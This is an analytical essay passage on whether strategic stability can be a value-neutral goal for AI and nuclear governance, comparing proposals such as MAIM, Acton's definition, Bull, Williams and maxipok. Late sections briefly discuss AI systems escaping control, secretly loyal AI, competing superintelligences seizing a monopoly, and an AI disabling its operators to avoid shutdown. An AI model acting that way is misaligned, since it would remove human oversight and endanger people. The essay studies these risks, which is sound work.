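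For the longer term, Drexler proposes defensive stability, in which each power has strong defences that do not threaten the others. States could compete at first, then change course once AI could design and manufacture defensive weapons on a large scale. Verification that reveals a weapon's limits without exposing its design would let rivals confirm that the weapons were defensive. This would help with a problem Drexler identified elsewhere, that arming to deter looks in practice like arming to dominate.

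The order in which the necessary technologies arrive matters. Drexler expects AI to produce provably secure software first, then verification methods, then enormous manufacturing capacity, and finally defensive weapons in overwhelming numbers. The same factories could produce offensive weapons before the defences were ready, so states would need working verification by the time the factories exist. They would also have to get through the period of moderate defences, which Kent's calculations suggest could be the least stable.

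It is also hard to build a weapon that can only defend. In 1987, Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could bind itself by building shields that can fire only in response to aggression. The shield's software would have to recognise aggression correctly, even when an enemy was trying to deceive it. Aarne and Petrie ask whether striking an enemy's weapons on the enemy's own territory could count as defence. If it could, a supposedly defensive system might be able to carry out a first strike.

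Effective shields would protect countries that are content with the territory they control. China, which wants to unite with Taiwan, could not do so by force if Taiwan had effective shields. Allies that rely on the threat of American retaliation might also worry if the weapons behind that threat disappeared before their own shields were ready.

### One lead, several verdicts

Suppose the United States builds superintelligence two years before anyone else, keeps it under control, and convincingly binds itself not to threaten any other country's survival. By the standard of MAIM, stability has failed because one state has a monopoly. A balance-of-power guarantee has also failed, but Patell and Guest's strategy has succeeded. Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller would judge the outcome largely by whether other societies could withstand an attack or accident involving the new AI. Mazarr would also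 be concerned if those societies had fallen decisively behind. Drexler would ask whether the weapons the superintelligence designed could be used for attack.

Suppose instead that two countries have equally capable AI and each could easily destroy the other's data centres. MAIM's supporters would consider this vulnerability useful, and a balance-of-power guarantee would still hold. Mazarr, however, would consider both societies badly prepared for a shock.

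| Proposal | What stays stable | For whom | Means | Whose interests give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No monopoly on superintelligence | States able to sabotage a superpower | Threats of sabotage, then inspections | The leading developer; people who would gain from faster progress |
| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | Societies' ability to absorb shocks, with no side decisively behind | The United States and China | Promises not to attack, intelligence, investment, resilience | People who want a way to stop a dangerous project |
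| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Survival of surprises with options left open | The United States | Resilience and countermeasures | Rivals, if the countermeasures threaten them |
| Balance-of-power guarantees (Aarne and Petrie) | Relative strength of the major powers | The major powers | Verified caps, sharing or vetoes | The leading state; states that are already weak |
| Restraint (Patell and Guest) | Survival of weaker rivals | The United States and its adversaries | Costly promises and limits on AI | Rivals that want equality |
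| Defensive stability (Drexler) | Security against attack | States content with their territory | Verified defensive weapons | States that want to change borders by force |

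## Can stability be specified without contestable values?

The proposals for keeping AI competition stable protect different things, and their supporters can all call the result stability. The fifth premise of the argument for stability as the goal is that people can settle what the word means without making value judgements that others would dispute. Wolfers (1952), a political scientist at Yale, examined a similar hope about "national security" in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*. He warned that the phrase might seem to offer a basis for broad agreement while letting people give any policy they favoured "an attractive and possibly deceptive name".

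Wolfers thought the phrase had some meaning, since security meant some protection for values a nation had already acquired, and people knew roughly what someone meant by complaining that a government neglected it. But after the First World War, France thought it would be secure only if Germany was militarily powerless, while President Wilson thought fair treatment would give Germany less reason to attack again. Wolfers concluded that advice to pursue security means little unless the adviser specifies how much security and by what means. He also thought such advice always involves a moral judgement, even if the adviser denies it. Someone who calls for stronger forces, for example, implies that they are worth a cut in welfare benefits or a longer period of military service.

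### Six choices behind any specification

Anyone who specifies stability has to make at least six choices. A choice is a matter of fact if evidence can settle it. It is a matter of convenience if a different answer would change the numbers but not the ranking of the options, as when measuring in feet instead of metres. It is a matter of value if a different answer would change the ranking and no evidence could show which answer is right.

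| Choice | Possible answers | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which event to avoid | A nuclear first strike; any war between nuclear powers; a monopoly on superintelligence | Value, if stability is the overall goal |
| Whose incentives count | Governments; companies; AI systems | Mostly fact, once the event is fixed |
| Against which shocks | A false alarm; a technological breakthrough; an irrational leader | Fact about how likely each is; value about which risks to accept |
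| Over what period | Five years; a century | Convenience if the ranking stays the same; otherwise value |
| From which distribution of power | Today's; an equal one; one that a rising state expects to reach | Value |
| How likelihood trades against severity | Fewest wars; fewest expected deaths; avoiding the worst war | Value |

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, defines strategic stability only in terms of a nuclear first strike, whereas New Paradigms Forum prefers a "more capacious" definition that covers more than nuclear weapons. Evidence can show what makes a first strike or another event more likely, but not which event is most important to prevent. For a researcher, choosing a definition may only be a choice of subject, which does not imply that other events are harmless. The choice becomes a value judgement when a government pursues stability in place of other goals, because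 the government will then tolerate more of whatever the definition leaves out.

Whose incentives count depends mainly on who can cause the event. If a submarine captain can launch without orders, the captain's incentives matter as well as the president's. If a company can start a training run that a rival state would bomb, the company's incentives matter too. People who would die from the fallout but have no weapons are not counted. This makes sense for predicting an attack, but it means a purely incentive-based definition leaves out their objections.

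Which shocks to guard against is partly a factual question. In the earlier examples, the threshold for striking was 40% for a state with exposed missiles and 83% for one with hidden missiles. A false alarm that raises the estimate to 50% would tempt only the first state to strike, while one that raises it to 90% would tempt both. Engineers can try to estimate how often each kind of alarm will occur, but they cannot determine whether a government should pay for protection against an alarm expected once in a thousand years. Wolfers observed that beyond some point more security is not worth the sacrifice, and that policymakers often disagree about where that point is.

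Changing the period over which risk is measured can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a treaty would keep the risk of war at 0.5% a year indefinitely, while a freeze on new weapons would remove the risk for ten years, after which cheating would raise it to 2% a year. Over ten years, the chance of war is 4.9% under the treaty and zero under the freeze. Over fifty years, it is 22% under the treaty and 55% under the freeze. The treaty becomes the safer choice after about 13 years, so choosing a period can mean choosing between the safety of people now and that of their children. Analysts who can't forecast AI more than five years ahead may have a practical reason to stop there, but the later risks still exist.

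People call a change destabilising only by comparison with some baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. At an event summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the Russia specialist Matthew Rojansky said that nuclear weapons contribute disproportionately to Russia's status as a great power. In the Russian view, he argued, strategic stability therefore requires other powers not to make Russia's arsenal less central or less effective. An American who thinks Russia has no right to that status would choose a different baseline. A guarantee that AI will not alter the balance of power raises the same difficulty, since a state that is catching up has no reason to accept today's balance as fair.

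### A likelier war or a deadlier one

Suppose arrangement A carries a 1% annual risk of a war that would kill 10 million people, while arrangement B carries a 0.1% annual risk of a war that would kill 200 million. Real choices can involve this trade-off, because larger arsenals may deter attacks better but would kill more people if deterrence failed.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war each year | 1% | 0.1% |
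| Deaths if war comes | 10 million | 200 million |
| Chance of at least one war in 50 years | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| Expected deaths per year | 100,000 | 200,000 |

If stability means that war is unlikely, B is more stable, because war is about eight times as likely under A over fifty years. But A has half as many expected deaths as B. In the narrow sense, stability concerns incentives to strike first, and these figures are not enough to rank A and B in that sense, because the risk of war might come from fear in one case and from faulty equipment in the other.

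Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths will prefer A. Someone else may think that much of the harm, such as the collapse of trust between great powers, would occur whether the war killed 10 million people or 200 million. War is ten times less likely each year under B, so this person will prefer B if they think its war would be less than ten times as bad as A's. A person who fears that 200 million deaths would bring down civilisation might consider B's war a hundred times as bad, and prefer A even more strongly than someone who only counts deaths. Research on famine or economic collapse could narrow these disagreements by showing what each war would do, but it could not show how much worse one set of consequences would be than the other.

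The parties might also disagree out of self-interest. Suppose all the deaths under A would occur in a border region of 50 million people, while those under B would be spread evenly over the 1.6 billion inhabitants of both countries, including that region. A border resident's annual risk of dying in the war would be 0.2% under A and 0.0125% under B. Everyone else would face no risk under A and a 0.0125% risk under B. Even if everyone agreed on these figures, border residents would choose B and the rest would choose A.

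A theorist could define stability as a low number of expected deaths, which would make A the more stable arrangement. This would be a strange use of the word, since war is much more likely under A, and it would build a judgement about severity into the definition. But if stability means only that war is unlikely, more stability is not always better. Anyone who wants to make stability the overall goal therefore has to decide how bad different wars are, or accept a goal that doesn't account for severity.

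Even the factual part of the comparison would be hard to measure. A has a 60.5% chance of lasting fifty years without a war, and B has a 95.1% chance. If historians initially thought their countries were equally likely to be living under A or B, fifty years of peace should raise their confidence in B only from 50% to 61%.

### Describing values without sharing them

Defenders of the fifth premise can reply that an analyst can describe what governments value without endorsing it. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the Cambridge philosopher Alexandrova considers this reply in another field. She calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it is an empirical claim about causes or statistics but the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed because researchers have to decide whether well-being consists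 of happiness, satisfaction with life or something else.

The parties' payoffs do not make a claim such as "Mobile missiles increase strategic stability" value-laden. Calculations of crisis stability use those payoffs as inputs, but an analyst can report them without endorsing them, just as a pollster can report that voters want lower taxes without agreeing. The analyst does make value judgements in choosing the event, the period and the other terms of the specification.

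The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid making even these judgements. He distinguished appraising, which means endorsing a standard and judging whether a thing meets it, from estimating, which means only measuring how far the thing has the features the standard describes. On this view, an analyst can say, "If stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first in the next ten years, mobile missiles increase it," and even someone who thinks stability is worthless could test that claim.

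Alexandrova answers that this only moves the value judgement, because somebody still has to choose the standard that follows the "if". She considers three ways to avoid the choice. Researchers could adopt their community's definition, but its members disagree. They could study every definition, but there are too many. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials and do only the measuring. But value judgements recur throughout the research, and what scientists learn about a subject helps them make those judgements better.

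Studying several definitions seems more practical for stability than for well-being. An analyst could take three events and three periods, report a result for each of the nine combinations, and let governments decide which ones matter. The third difficulty is more serious. Kent's index needed a list of the assets a nuclear war might destroy, so someone had to decide how much weight to give the population relative to war industries. As a description of what Soviet leaders cared about, the weighting was a factual question, but the less evidence analysts had, the more easily their own priorities could influence the answer.

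A second reply is that people can measure stability objectively once they have stipulated what it means. Alexandrova broadly agrees. She calls a mixed claim impartial if, after researchers have used their values to choose measures, methods and how much evidence to demand, those values play no further part in whether they accept the result. By this standard, American and Chinese analysts could agree on whether a treaty had reduced the temptation to strike first, just as a landlord and a tenant can agree on whether a building meets the fire code even if one of them thinks the code is too strict.

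Such agreement would be valuable in negotiations. Baldwin, a political scientist writing in the 1990s about the concept of security, warns that without clear concepts scholars talk past each other and policymakers have trouble telling policies apart. But agreeing on a stipulation does not justify it. A negotiator who gets everyone to judge the freeze and the treaty over ten years has ensured that the freeze will win, however objective the analysis is.

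Alexandrova identifies two dangers in mixed claims. Researchers may impose a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may not notice that they have made a value judgement. She recounts a British Treasury economist telling a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means!" A strategist who calls a weapon "destabilising" without saying which event it makes more likely may also be making a value judgement without noticing it.

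She proposes stating the value assumptions openly, checking whether the results still hold when people disagree about those assumptions, and consulting the people concerned. Her summary of the argument, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, bases the legitimacy of the research on this openness and inclusion, not on finding the true theory of well-being. Consultation about strategic stability would have to include countries without nuclear weapons that would suffer from a nuclear war. It might not produce agreement, though, because the people on the border in the earlier example have a good reason to keep disagreeing with everyone else.

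### How much of the dispute is about a word

A third reply is that people disagree about stability only at the edges and share a core meaning. The British philosopher Gallie offers a way to test this in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He argued that some disputes about the proper use of a word are genuine even though no argument can end them. He imagined a sport resembling skittles, with no points or judges, in which one team specialises in fast bowling and another in accurate bowling. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they think it plays best. The teams all follow the example of the same earlier players but admire different things about how those players bowled.

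Gallie thought "democracy" worked in a similar way. Some people take it to mean mainly the power to remove a government, others equal access to office, and others active participation in politics. They all draw on the same long tradition of revolts against inequality.

"Strategic stability" meets most of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. It is usually a term of approval, it has several parts that people rank differently, and people keep adapting it to unforeseen circumstances. Governments also use it against one another, knowing that their rivals use it differently.

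Strategic stability fits his last two conditions less well. The first is that all the users of a contested concept accept the authority of a common example. The obvious example is the Soviet-American balance of the later Cold War, but Putin and Xi objected to defining stability in purely nuclear terms, and Colin Gray thought the American theory of stability got deterrence wrong. The second is that competition between the users makes it plausible that they will preserve or improve on what was good in the example. But Acton thinks the lack of an agreed definition leads people to argue at cross purposes about missile defence and precise conventional weapons.

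Gallie used these two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones, in which one word covers several ideas that people could distinguish. Much of the dispute about strategic stability seems to be confusion of this kind. If the United States wants fewer warheads on each missile and China wants fewer arms sales to Taiwan, the two governments could use different terms for the two aims.

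This supports the reply that there is a core. People who want a broad definition and people who want a narrow one can usually agree that a crisis is unstable if both governments are about to launch missiles out of fear. Some choices also don't depend on how much weight people give to severity. If the war under arrangement B would kill 5 million people instead of 200 million, it would be both less likely and less deadly than the war under A, so anyone comparing them only by the likelihood and total deaths of war would choose B. A measure that makes false alarms rarer without weakening anyone's ability to retaliate has a similar advantage.

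But governments don't usually need a theory of stability to choose an option that is better in every respect. They need one when missile defence would protect a city but alarm a rival, or when a lead in AI might prevent one war and provoke another. Such cases fall outside the core. Separate terms would clarify what governments disagree about, but governments would still have to decide how much of one aim to give up for another.

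### Acton's narrow definition

Acton makes perhaps the best attempt to define the core. On his definition, deterrence between two states is stable when the fear that the other side will go first with nuclear weapons in a crisis gives neither government a reason, real or perceived, to alter its force posture. Force posture includes how many weapons a state has, where it keeps them, how ready they are and whether it uses them. The definition therefore combines crisis stability and arms race stability, which he regards as the same phenomenon on different timescales.

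Acton's historical cases involve responses on different timescales. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the east coast of the United States, which responded within hours or days by raising the alert level at five bomber bases. In early 1962, Khrushchev learned that American officials had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. This seems to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba, a response that took months. Building new missiles for the same reason would take years. All three responses would indicate instability by Acton's definition, although none is a nuclear attack.

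Acton's full definition covers incentives that a government "has or perceives", whereas the Carnegie Endowment's summary of his remarks at the 2013 event mentions only perceived incentives. Under the full definition, a relationship is already unstable if a rival can secretly track a government's submarines, because that government has a reason to change its posture even though it does not know it. The relationship is also unstable if a government wrongly believes its submarines are exposed. To apply the definition, an analyst therefore needs to know both what the weapons can do and what the leaders believe. Wolfers similarly distinguished security as the absence of threats from security as the absence of fear.

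The definition comes close to being value-free. An analyst can investigate whether fear of a first strike led a state to hide its missiles, and does not have to decide whether the state deserved to be afraid, how to weigh deaths, or which distribution of power is fair. But the definition does not specify how strong an incentive has to be. If even a slight reason to build one more missile counts, perhaps no two nuclear rivals have ever been stable. Acton writes that there was generally "a sufficient degree" of crisis stability during the Cold War. Someone has to decide how much is sufficient, and a cautious person will demand more than someone who worries about the cost.

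Motives are also hard to measure. Some American analysts expected the Soviet Union to stop building missiles in the 1970s once it could reliably retaliate. It kept building them, and later interviews with Soviet officials suggest that the arms industry had pushed through more weapons than the armed forces requested. Those extra weapons count as instability by Acton's definition only if fear of an American first strike was also a reason for building them. He thinks similar fears may be contributing to China's build-up, but says outsiders don't have enough information to separate them from bureaucratic motives.

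Acton's definition counts only fear of a first strike, so it leaves out a state that is losing a conventional war and uses a nuclear weapon to make its enemy back down. He argues that this danger needs different remedies. Protecting missiles and improving warning systems reduce the fear of a first strike, whereas a losing state might need stronger conventional forces or a credible promise from its enemy not to overthrow its government.

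Reducing the danger that a state will use nuclear weapons in desperation can increase the danger that it will use them out of fear of a first strike. Some American strategists want the ability to destroy a smaller power's nuclear weapons because they think its leader would then be less likely to use them in desperation. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a war without this ability there is a 1% chance that the smaller power will use nuclear weapons out of fear of a first strike and a 6% chance that it will use them in desperation. With the ability, the chances are 3% and 2%. The total risk falls from 7% to 5%, but the relationship is less stable by Acton's definition, which counts only the fear of a first strike. The strategists may be wrong about how the leader would react. Acton wants to keep the two dangers separate so that people can argue about this trade-off.

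The definition also omits conventional wars, launches caused purely by accident, and how many people a war would kill. Acton treats stability as only one test of nuclear policy, alongside how well the policy deters, what it costs, and how it affects domestic politics and alliances. He would have preferred a less grand name, such as "deterrence stability". His definition can avoid most disputes about values because someone else has to weigh the different aims. A government that made stability in this sense its overall goal would lose that advantage.

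### The definition in a race for superintelligence

Taken literally, Acton's definition covers only part of a race for superintelligence. If a state disperses its missiles because AI might help a rival find and destroy them in a crisis, the relationship is unstable under this definition. But suppose the state bombs its rival's data centres with conventional weapons because it expects superintelligence to give the rival a decisive advantage in five years. If it does not fear a nuclear first strike, its attack does not count as instability, even though many proposals for stability in AI are meant to prevent such attacks.

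We could adapt the definition by calling the race stable if neither state has or perceives an incentive to change its AI programme for fear that the other will use superintelligence to dominate it. This covers the preventive motive, but every substituted term causes difficulties. An AI programme includes chips and power plants that serve ordinary customers, so it is harder to separate from the rest of the economy than a missile force is. We would also have to drop "in a crisis", because a state may fear a slow change in peacetime. And if building superintelligence is the same act as using it, the definition loses the nuclear version's distinction between having a weapon and attacking with it.

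"Dominate" is the hardest term to specify without a contestable value judgement. Observers can usually agree that a nuclear weapon has exploded without agreeing on who was in the right. But suppose the leader in AI takes over most of a rival's export markets, persuades its allies to change sides and forces it to give up a claim to disputed territory, all without any fighting. Whether this is domination or successful competition depends partly on what the rival was entitled to keep, so a Chinese official and an American official could agree on every event and still disagree about whether it was domination.

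The motives for an AI build-up would be even harder to identify than those for the Soviet one. A government might buy a million AI chips because it fears its rival, wants faster economic growth, or both. A race between two governments only for profit would be stable by the adapted definition, even if both were neglecting safety and likely to lose control of their AI.

The two states could still negotiate a narrower definition. They might agree, for instance, that an AI-assisted attack on nuclear command systems counts as domination and that losing export markets does not. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1990, when they singled out the nuclear first strike and named the kinds of missile that encouraged it. Such a definition could be neutral between the two rivals, but it would still depend on values, because each government would have had to decide which losses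 it could accept.

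## Stability compared with good outcomes as a goal

The argument for stability is that governments should aim for it instead of good outcomes, because people disagree about which outcomes are good and the governance of advanced AI needs a goal they can share. Political thinkers have long debated whether order should come before other aims. Hedley Bull, Bernard Williams and John Gray gave some of the best-known modern answers.

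### The case for putting order first

Bull was an Australian scholar of international relations who admired Schelling's work on arms control. In a 1971 essay, he defined international order as the pattern of relations that sustains the elementary goals of coexistence among states, such as limiting violence, keeping promises and respecting each state's jurisdiction. He wanted a definition that would apply equally well to a world arranged to suit the United States, the Soviet Union or China. He complained that Westerners often used "order" and "stability" to mean whatever arrangements suited the West.

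Bull thought people could define justice only subjectively, and that the world had no process for deciding what was good for it as a whole. He argued that private individuals who claim to speak for mankind represent nobody in particular, whereas even a tyrannical government expresses the interests of some part of the world. If some states try to impose justice without a consensus about what it requires, they may destroy the limited agreement that lets states coexist. His view is close to the first premise.

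Bull thought that no kind of justice is possible without some order, but he denied that this makes preserving order more important than justice in any particular case. A strong order can survive some disruption. For example, the disorder was local and temporary when Britain suppressed the slave trade with the backing of the Congress of Vienna. Bull also cited the Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui, who held that peace is important because human beings have dignity and worth. If so, a peace that degraded people would lose much of its importance.

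*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, by the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), makes a similar argument about politics within a state. Williams identified the first political question as how to secure "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation". It comes first because a society has to answer it before it can answer, or even ask, any other, and the society has to keep answering it as circumstances change. Williams objected to theories that treat politics as applied morality. When Rawls wrote of a "mere modus vivendi", Williams replied that experience suggests people who have one are already lucky.

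But Williams considered order necessary for a legitimate state, not sufficient. A reign of terror does not answer the first question, because people wanted the state to save them from terror. A state that claims authority over people must therefore justify its power to each of them, and its ability to coerce them is not a justification. Williams called this the basic legitimation demand. He contrasted such states with ancient Sparta, which openly treated its enslaved Helots as enemies and at one time declared war on them again whenever new officials took office.

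Two nuclear rivals that deter each other resemble Sparta and the Helots in that neither claims the other has a duty to obey. The demand for justification does not arise between them, though it does between each government and its own people. It would also arise if one state used AI to dominate the world and then told everyone else that resistance was wrong.

Gray, a British philosopher, comes closest to making coexistence the goal. According to a review published by the Hoover Institution, his book *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) distinguishes two liberal projects. The first, which Gray associates with Locke and Rawls, is to design a single ideal regime. The second, which he associates with Hobbes, is to create institutions that let different ways of life coexist peacefully. Gray calls the second project modus vivendi. He uses the phrase more broadly than Rawls does, because it also covers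 parties who are not waiting for a chance to dominate one another. He bases the project on value-pluralism, the view that there are many human goods and that some cannot be ranked. If a monk's life is neither better nor worse than a merchant's, nobody can justify forcing either life on someone by claiming it is superior.

Horton, a political philosopher at Keele University, points out that many ways of life reject value-pluralism, so Gray is relying on a theory as contested as the liberal principles of justice he criticises. Horton is also surprised that Gray says so little about ways of life that are substantially bad. He would keep the idea of modus vivendi but drop value-pluralism, since people can have many practical and principled reasons for wanting to live together in peace.

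*Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, Hausheer's review of the same book, raises the more difficult objection that a member of a warrior class may prefer dominating others, or dying in battle, to coexisting peacefully. Even less warlike groups disagree about what counts as interference, as the US and Chinese governments do over Taiwan.

Defenders of stability can also argue, more practically, that although people may never agree on what is good, a large enough war would destroy every society that might have reached agreement. A government that delays a just reform can often carry it out later, though too late for some people, whereas nobody can rebuild a civilisation after everyone has died. This is a powerful reason to prevent such a war. But it is also a reason to prevent anything else that would permanently remove the alternatives, including extinction caused by AI or a tyranny that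 nobody could overthrow, even though such a tyranny might be extremely stable.

### Whether disagreement leads to stability

People disagree about which outcomes are good, but governments can cooperate without sharing a goal. Bull described an arms control agreement as a bargain, and a bargain only has to benefit both sides. For example, a government might offer its rival advanced chips in return for inspections of the rival's data centres, and the two could sign for entirely different reasons.

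Even if governance needs a shared goal, people who disagree about the best outcomes can still agree about the worst. A Chinese communist and an American libertarian want very different societies, but neither wants AI to kill everyone. Avoiding extinction is at least as easy to agree on as avoiding a first strike, so the first premise gives no special support to stability.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that governance may pursue only goals that rivals share. If "share" means that every rival accepts the goal, the premise rules out stability too, because a government that expects to win the AI race may reject it, as Hausheer's warrior would. If it means that most rivals accept the goal, the premise also allows avoiding extinction, preventing pandemics and probably several other goals, so stability is not the only one left.

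### Five hard cases

Stability can replace good outcomes as a goal only if pursuing it leads to acceptable decisions even when the two conflict. The table assesses five possible futures under the narrow sense of stability and Edward Warner's two broader ones.

| Future | No reason to strike first | No war between nuclear powers | Harmonious relations between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power has a decisive advantage | Passes once it has disarmed its rivals | Passes | Fails if the weaker states resent it |
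| A tyranny lasts through surveillance | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| Two blocs bargain over third countries | Passes | Passes | Passes only between the blocs |
| Power concentrates inside each state | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| Rivals race steadily with unsafe AI | Passes between the states | Passes | Can pass until a disaster |

A state with a decisive advantage may have a strong reason to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons. If it would lose 5 whether it struck first or second, and rates the present peace as a loss of 10, it does better by striking even if it has nothing to fear. Once it has disarmed everyone else and is the only nuclear power, nobody has both the means and a reason to launch a disarming strike.

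A defender of stability can exclude this case by defining stability as a relationship between powers that can all retaliate. That definition involves no moral judgement, but it doesn't explain why a world with several such powers is better than a world with one. A defender can add that rivals might start a war to stop a state from becoming dominant. This is a factual objection to the attempt, so once a state has succeeded, the defender has to object to domination itself.

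Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss a version of this case in which the powers are superintelligent AI systems acting on their own. They ask whether humanity would be safer with one such system or many, and tentatively prefer many. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single system gives humanity a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, whereas 100 systems would include about ten friendly ones. This assumes that each system turns out well or badly independently of the others. If developers build them all by the same flawed method, the systems may share the flaw, and having many would give little protection.

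In their model, the first AI gains a monopoly if it can prepare an attack before the second can catch up and prepare a defence. In one example, the second AI's lag is ten times as long as the attack's preparation, and a monopoly is almost certain. In another, the attack takes twice as long to prepare as the lag, defence is quick, and the chance of a monopoly is about 0.3%. Such a model could help someone prevent a monopoly, but they want to prevent one because they think humans would fare better without it. They accept that a monopoly could be better for humans than endless conflict between many AI systems.

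Strategic stability could coexist with a durable tyranny. The forum post *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways AI could help someone establish totalitarian rule, including better surveillance and AI systems secretly loyal to one person. It also lists AI that developers successfully align to bad values, so solving the technical problem of controlling AI would not be enough to prevent totalitarian rule. A ruler who no longer feared a coup might even be a steadier nuclear rival than an insecure one.

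Tyrannies have often been brittle, and their collapse has often endangered their neighbours, so a defender of stability can object to them without appealing to other values. This reply may stop working if AI lets a ruler detect every conspiracy and replace disloyal soldiers with machines. The defender could then borrow Williams's argument that terror is no solution to the first political question. Williams also held that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance, which would rule out a regime that used AI propaganda to make its subjects content.

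Williams insisted that his basic legitimation demand was part of politics itself and not a moral principle prior to it. Critics accuse him of bringing in moral claims without saying so, but Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, argues that they misread the demand. Even if Hall is right, whether a state meets the demand depends on whether its power is acceptable to each of its subjects, so a defender who uses it no longer defines stability purely by incentives.

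Two AI powers could agree to stay out of each other's regions and divide the resources of the countries in between. If the resources are worth 100 and each power would lose 20 in a war over them, an even split gives each power 50 and no reason to fight. Neither power counts what the countries in between have lost. Bull thought great powers often maintained order this way, and he gave Soviet control of eastern Europe and American control of the Caribbean as examples. In his view, these arrangements did help maintain international order, but they were systematically unjust to smaller states.

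If a smaller country could build nuclear weapons or draw the two powers into war, a defender could call the bargain unstable on factual grounds. But the weakest countries can do neither, and including them because their people matter is a value judgement. If the definition of stability leaves them out, the bargain looks better the more helpless they are.

Stability between states can coexist with a dangerous concentration of power inside them. Two governments could keep secure nuclear forces, trade freely and respect each other's borders while a few people in each country take control of its AI and then of everything else. Bull thought the system of sovereign states tends to make governments indifferent to what happens inside other states. When governments recognise each other's sovereignty, they enter what he called a conspiracy of silence about the rights of their own citizens.

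Concentrated power could make war more or less likely, depending on the country and the leader. It may leave fewer officials able to stop a reckless leader, but a leader with fewer domestic opponents may also find it easier to keep a promise to a rival. A defender of stability as a goal therefore cannot assume that concentrated power is always destabilizing.

Measures that help stability between states could make this problem worse. Inspectors could watch five large AI sites more easily than five hundred small ones, but whoever controlled the five sites would have a great deal of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. They want to prevent a "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence.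 Nuclear strategists had no reason to include this danger in their definitions of stability.

Two states may be in a stable race, deploying AI at a steady, equal pace with neither fearing an attack, while both use systems that could escape control. If each state has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one in twenty years is 33%.

The defender's better reply here is to count AI systems among the powers whose incentives matter. If a system would gain by disabling its operators before they can shut it down, it has a reason to strike first, and the situation is unstable in almost the original sense. An analyst could test for this without judging what the future should look like. But the reply covers only AI that attacks in pursuit of its goals. It doesn't cover a disaster caused by faulty software, or people slowly handing over decisions until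 they can't take them back.

### Three rival goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different priority in 2002. His rule, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He uses that term for both human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb and acknowledged that people have other moral aims.

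Maxipok and stability can lead to opposite policies. Suppose a treaty would reduce the chance of a great-power war from 10% to 5% but raise the chance of a permanent world tyranny from 1% to 4%. If one such war in ten would end civilisation for good, the treaty halves the existential risk from war, from 1% to 0.5%. But the total existential risk, including tyranny, rises from 2% to 4.5%. Someone who follows maxipok would therefore refuse a treaty that someone who aims only to avoid war would sign.

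Maxipok is a better guide than stability in the cases of the tyranny and the unsafe race, because both are threats by its standard. How it applies to the two blocs is less clear, since smaller countries could suffer for a century without humanity losing its long-term potential. Applying maxipok also requires value judgements. Almost everyone can recognise extinction, but people who disagree about which developments are desirable will disagree about when humanity has lost its potential for them. For example, a devout ruler might regard a permanently secular world as a catastrophe, and his opponents might not.

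In *Better Futures*, MacAskill treats avoiding catastrophe as only part of the task and explores how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of what it could, the expected value is 8% of the best possible outcome. Raising the chance of survival to 90% increases this to 9%, while raising the achievement to 20% instead increases it to 16%. These figures are invented, and people who deny that futures can be scored on a single scale would reject the calculation.

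In Forethought's essay *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill responds to disagreement about the best future by proposing that society aim for an intermediate stage, which he calls viatopia. A society that has reached this stage is heading for a "near-best" future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks a final destination, and with "protopianism", which solves urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism would leave people without a way to choose among the many problems that superintelligence would raise at once.

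His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to coordinate to avoid war. He also wants people to reflect on their values, and he wants better arguments to win out over time. The list also includes stability, but only enough to stop others from easily overturning these arrangements.

Viatopia as a goal would rule out most of the five hard cases, because they leave most people unable to influence where society goes next. But rivals would have to agree on more to pursue viatopia than to pursue stability, and a government that believes it already knows the truth has little reason to keep other options open. Gray might also object to the definition. If value-pluralism is right, many good futures may be impossible to rank, and "near-best" may then have no definite meaning.

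Convergence Analysis, a research group, wants AI governance to work backwards from an explicit end state. It borrows the military term "theory of victory" for a description of that end state and a plausible strategy for reaching it. The end state must provide existential security, meaning that existential risk from AI stays negligible indefinitely or for long enough to plan carefully. The group suggests an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The group also requires that humanity keep its options open, and it leaves designing a flourishing society for later.

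By this standard, mutual assured destruction was never a theory of victory, because it works only if leaders behave more or less rationally. An arrangement with a 1% annual risk of failure has an expected life of about 100 years and a 63% chance of failing within a century. At an annual risk of 0.1%, the expected life is about 1,000 years, and the chance of failure within a century is 9.5%. Both arrangements might look stable to a government that plans ten years ahead.

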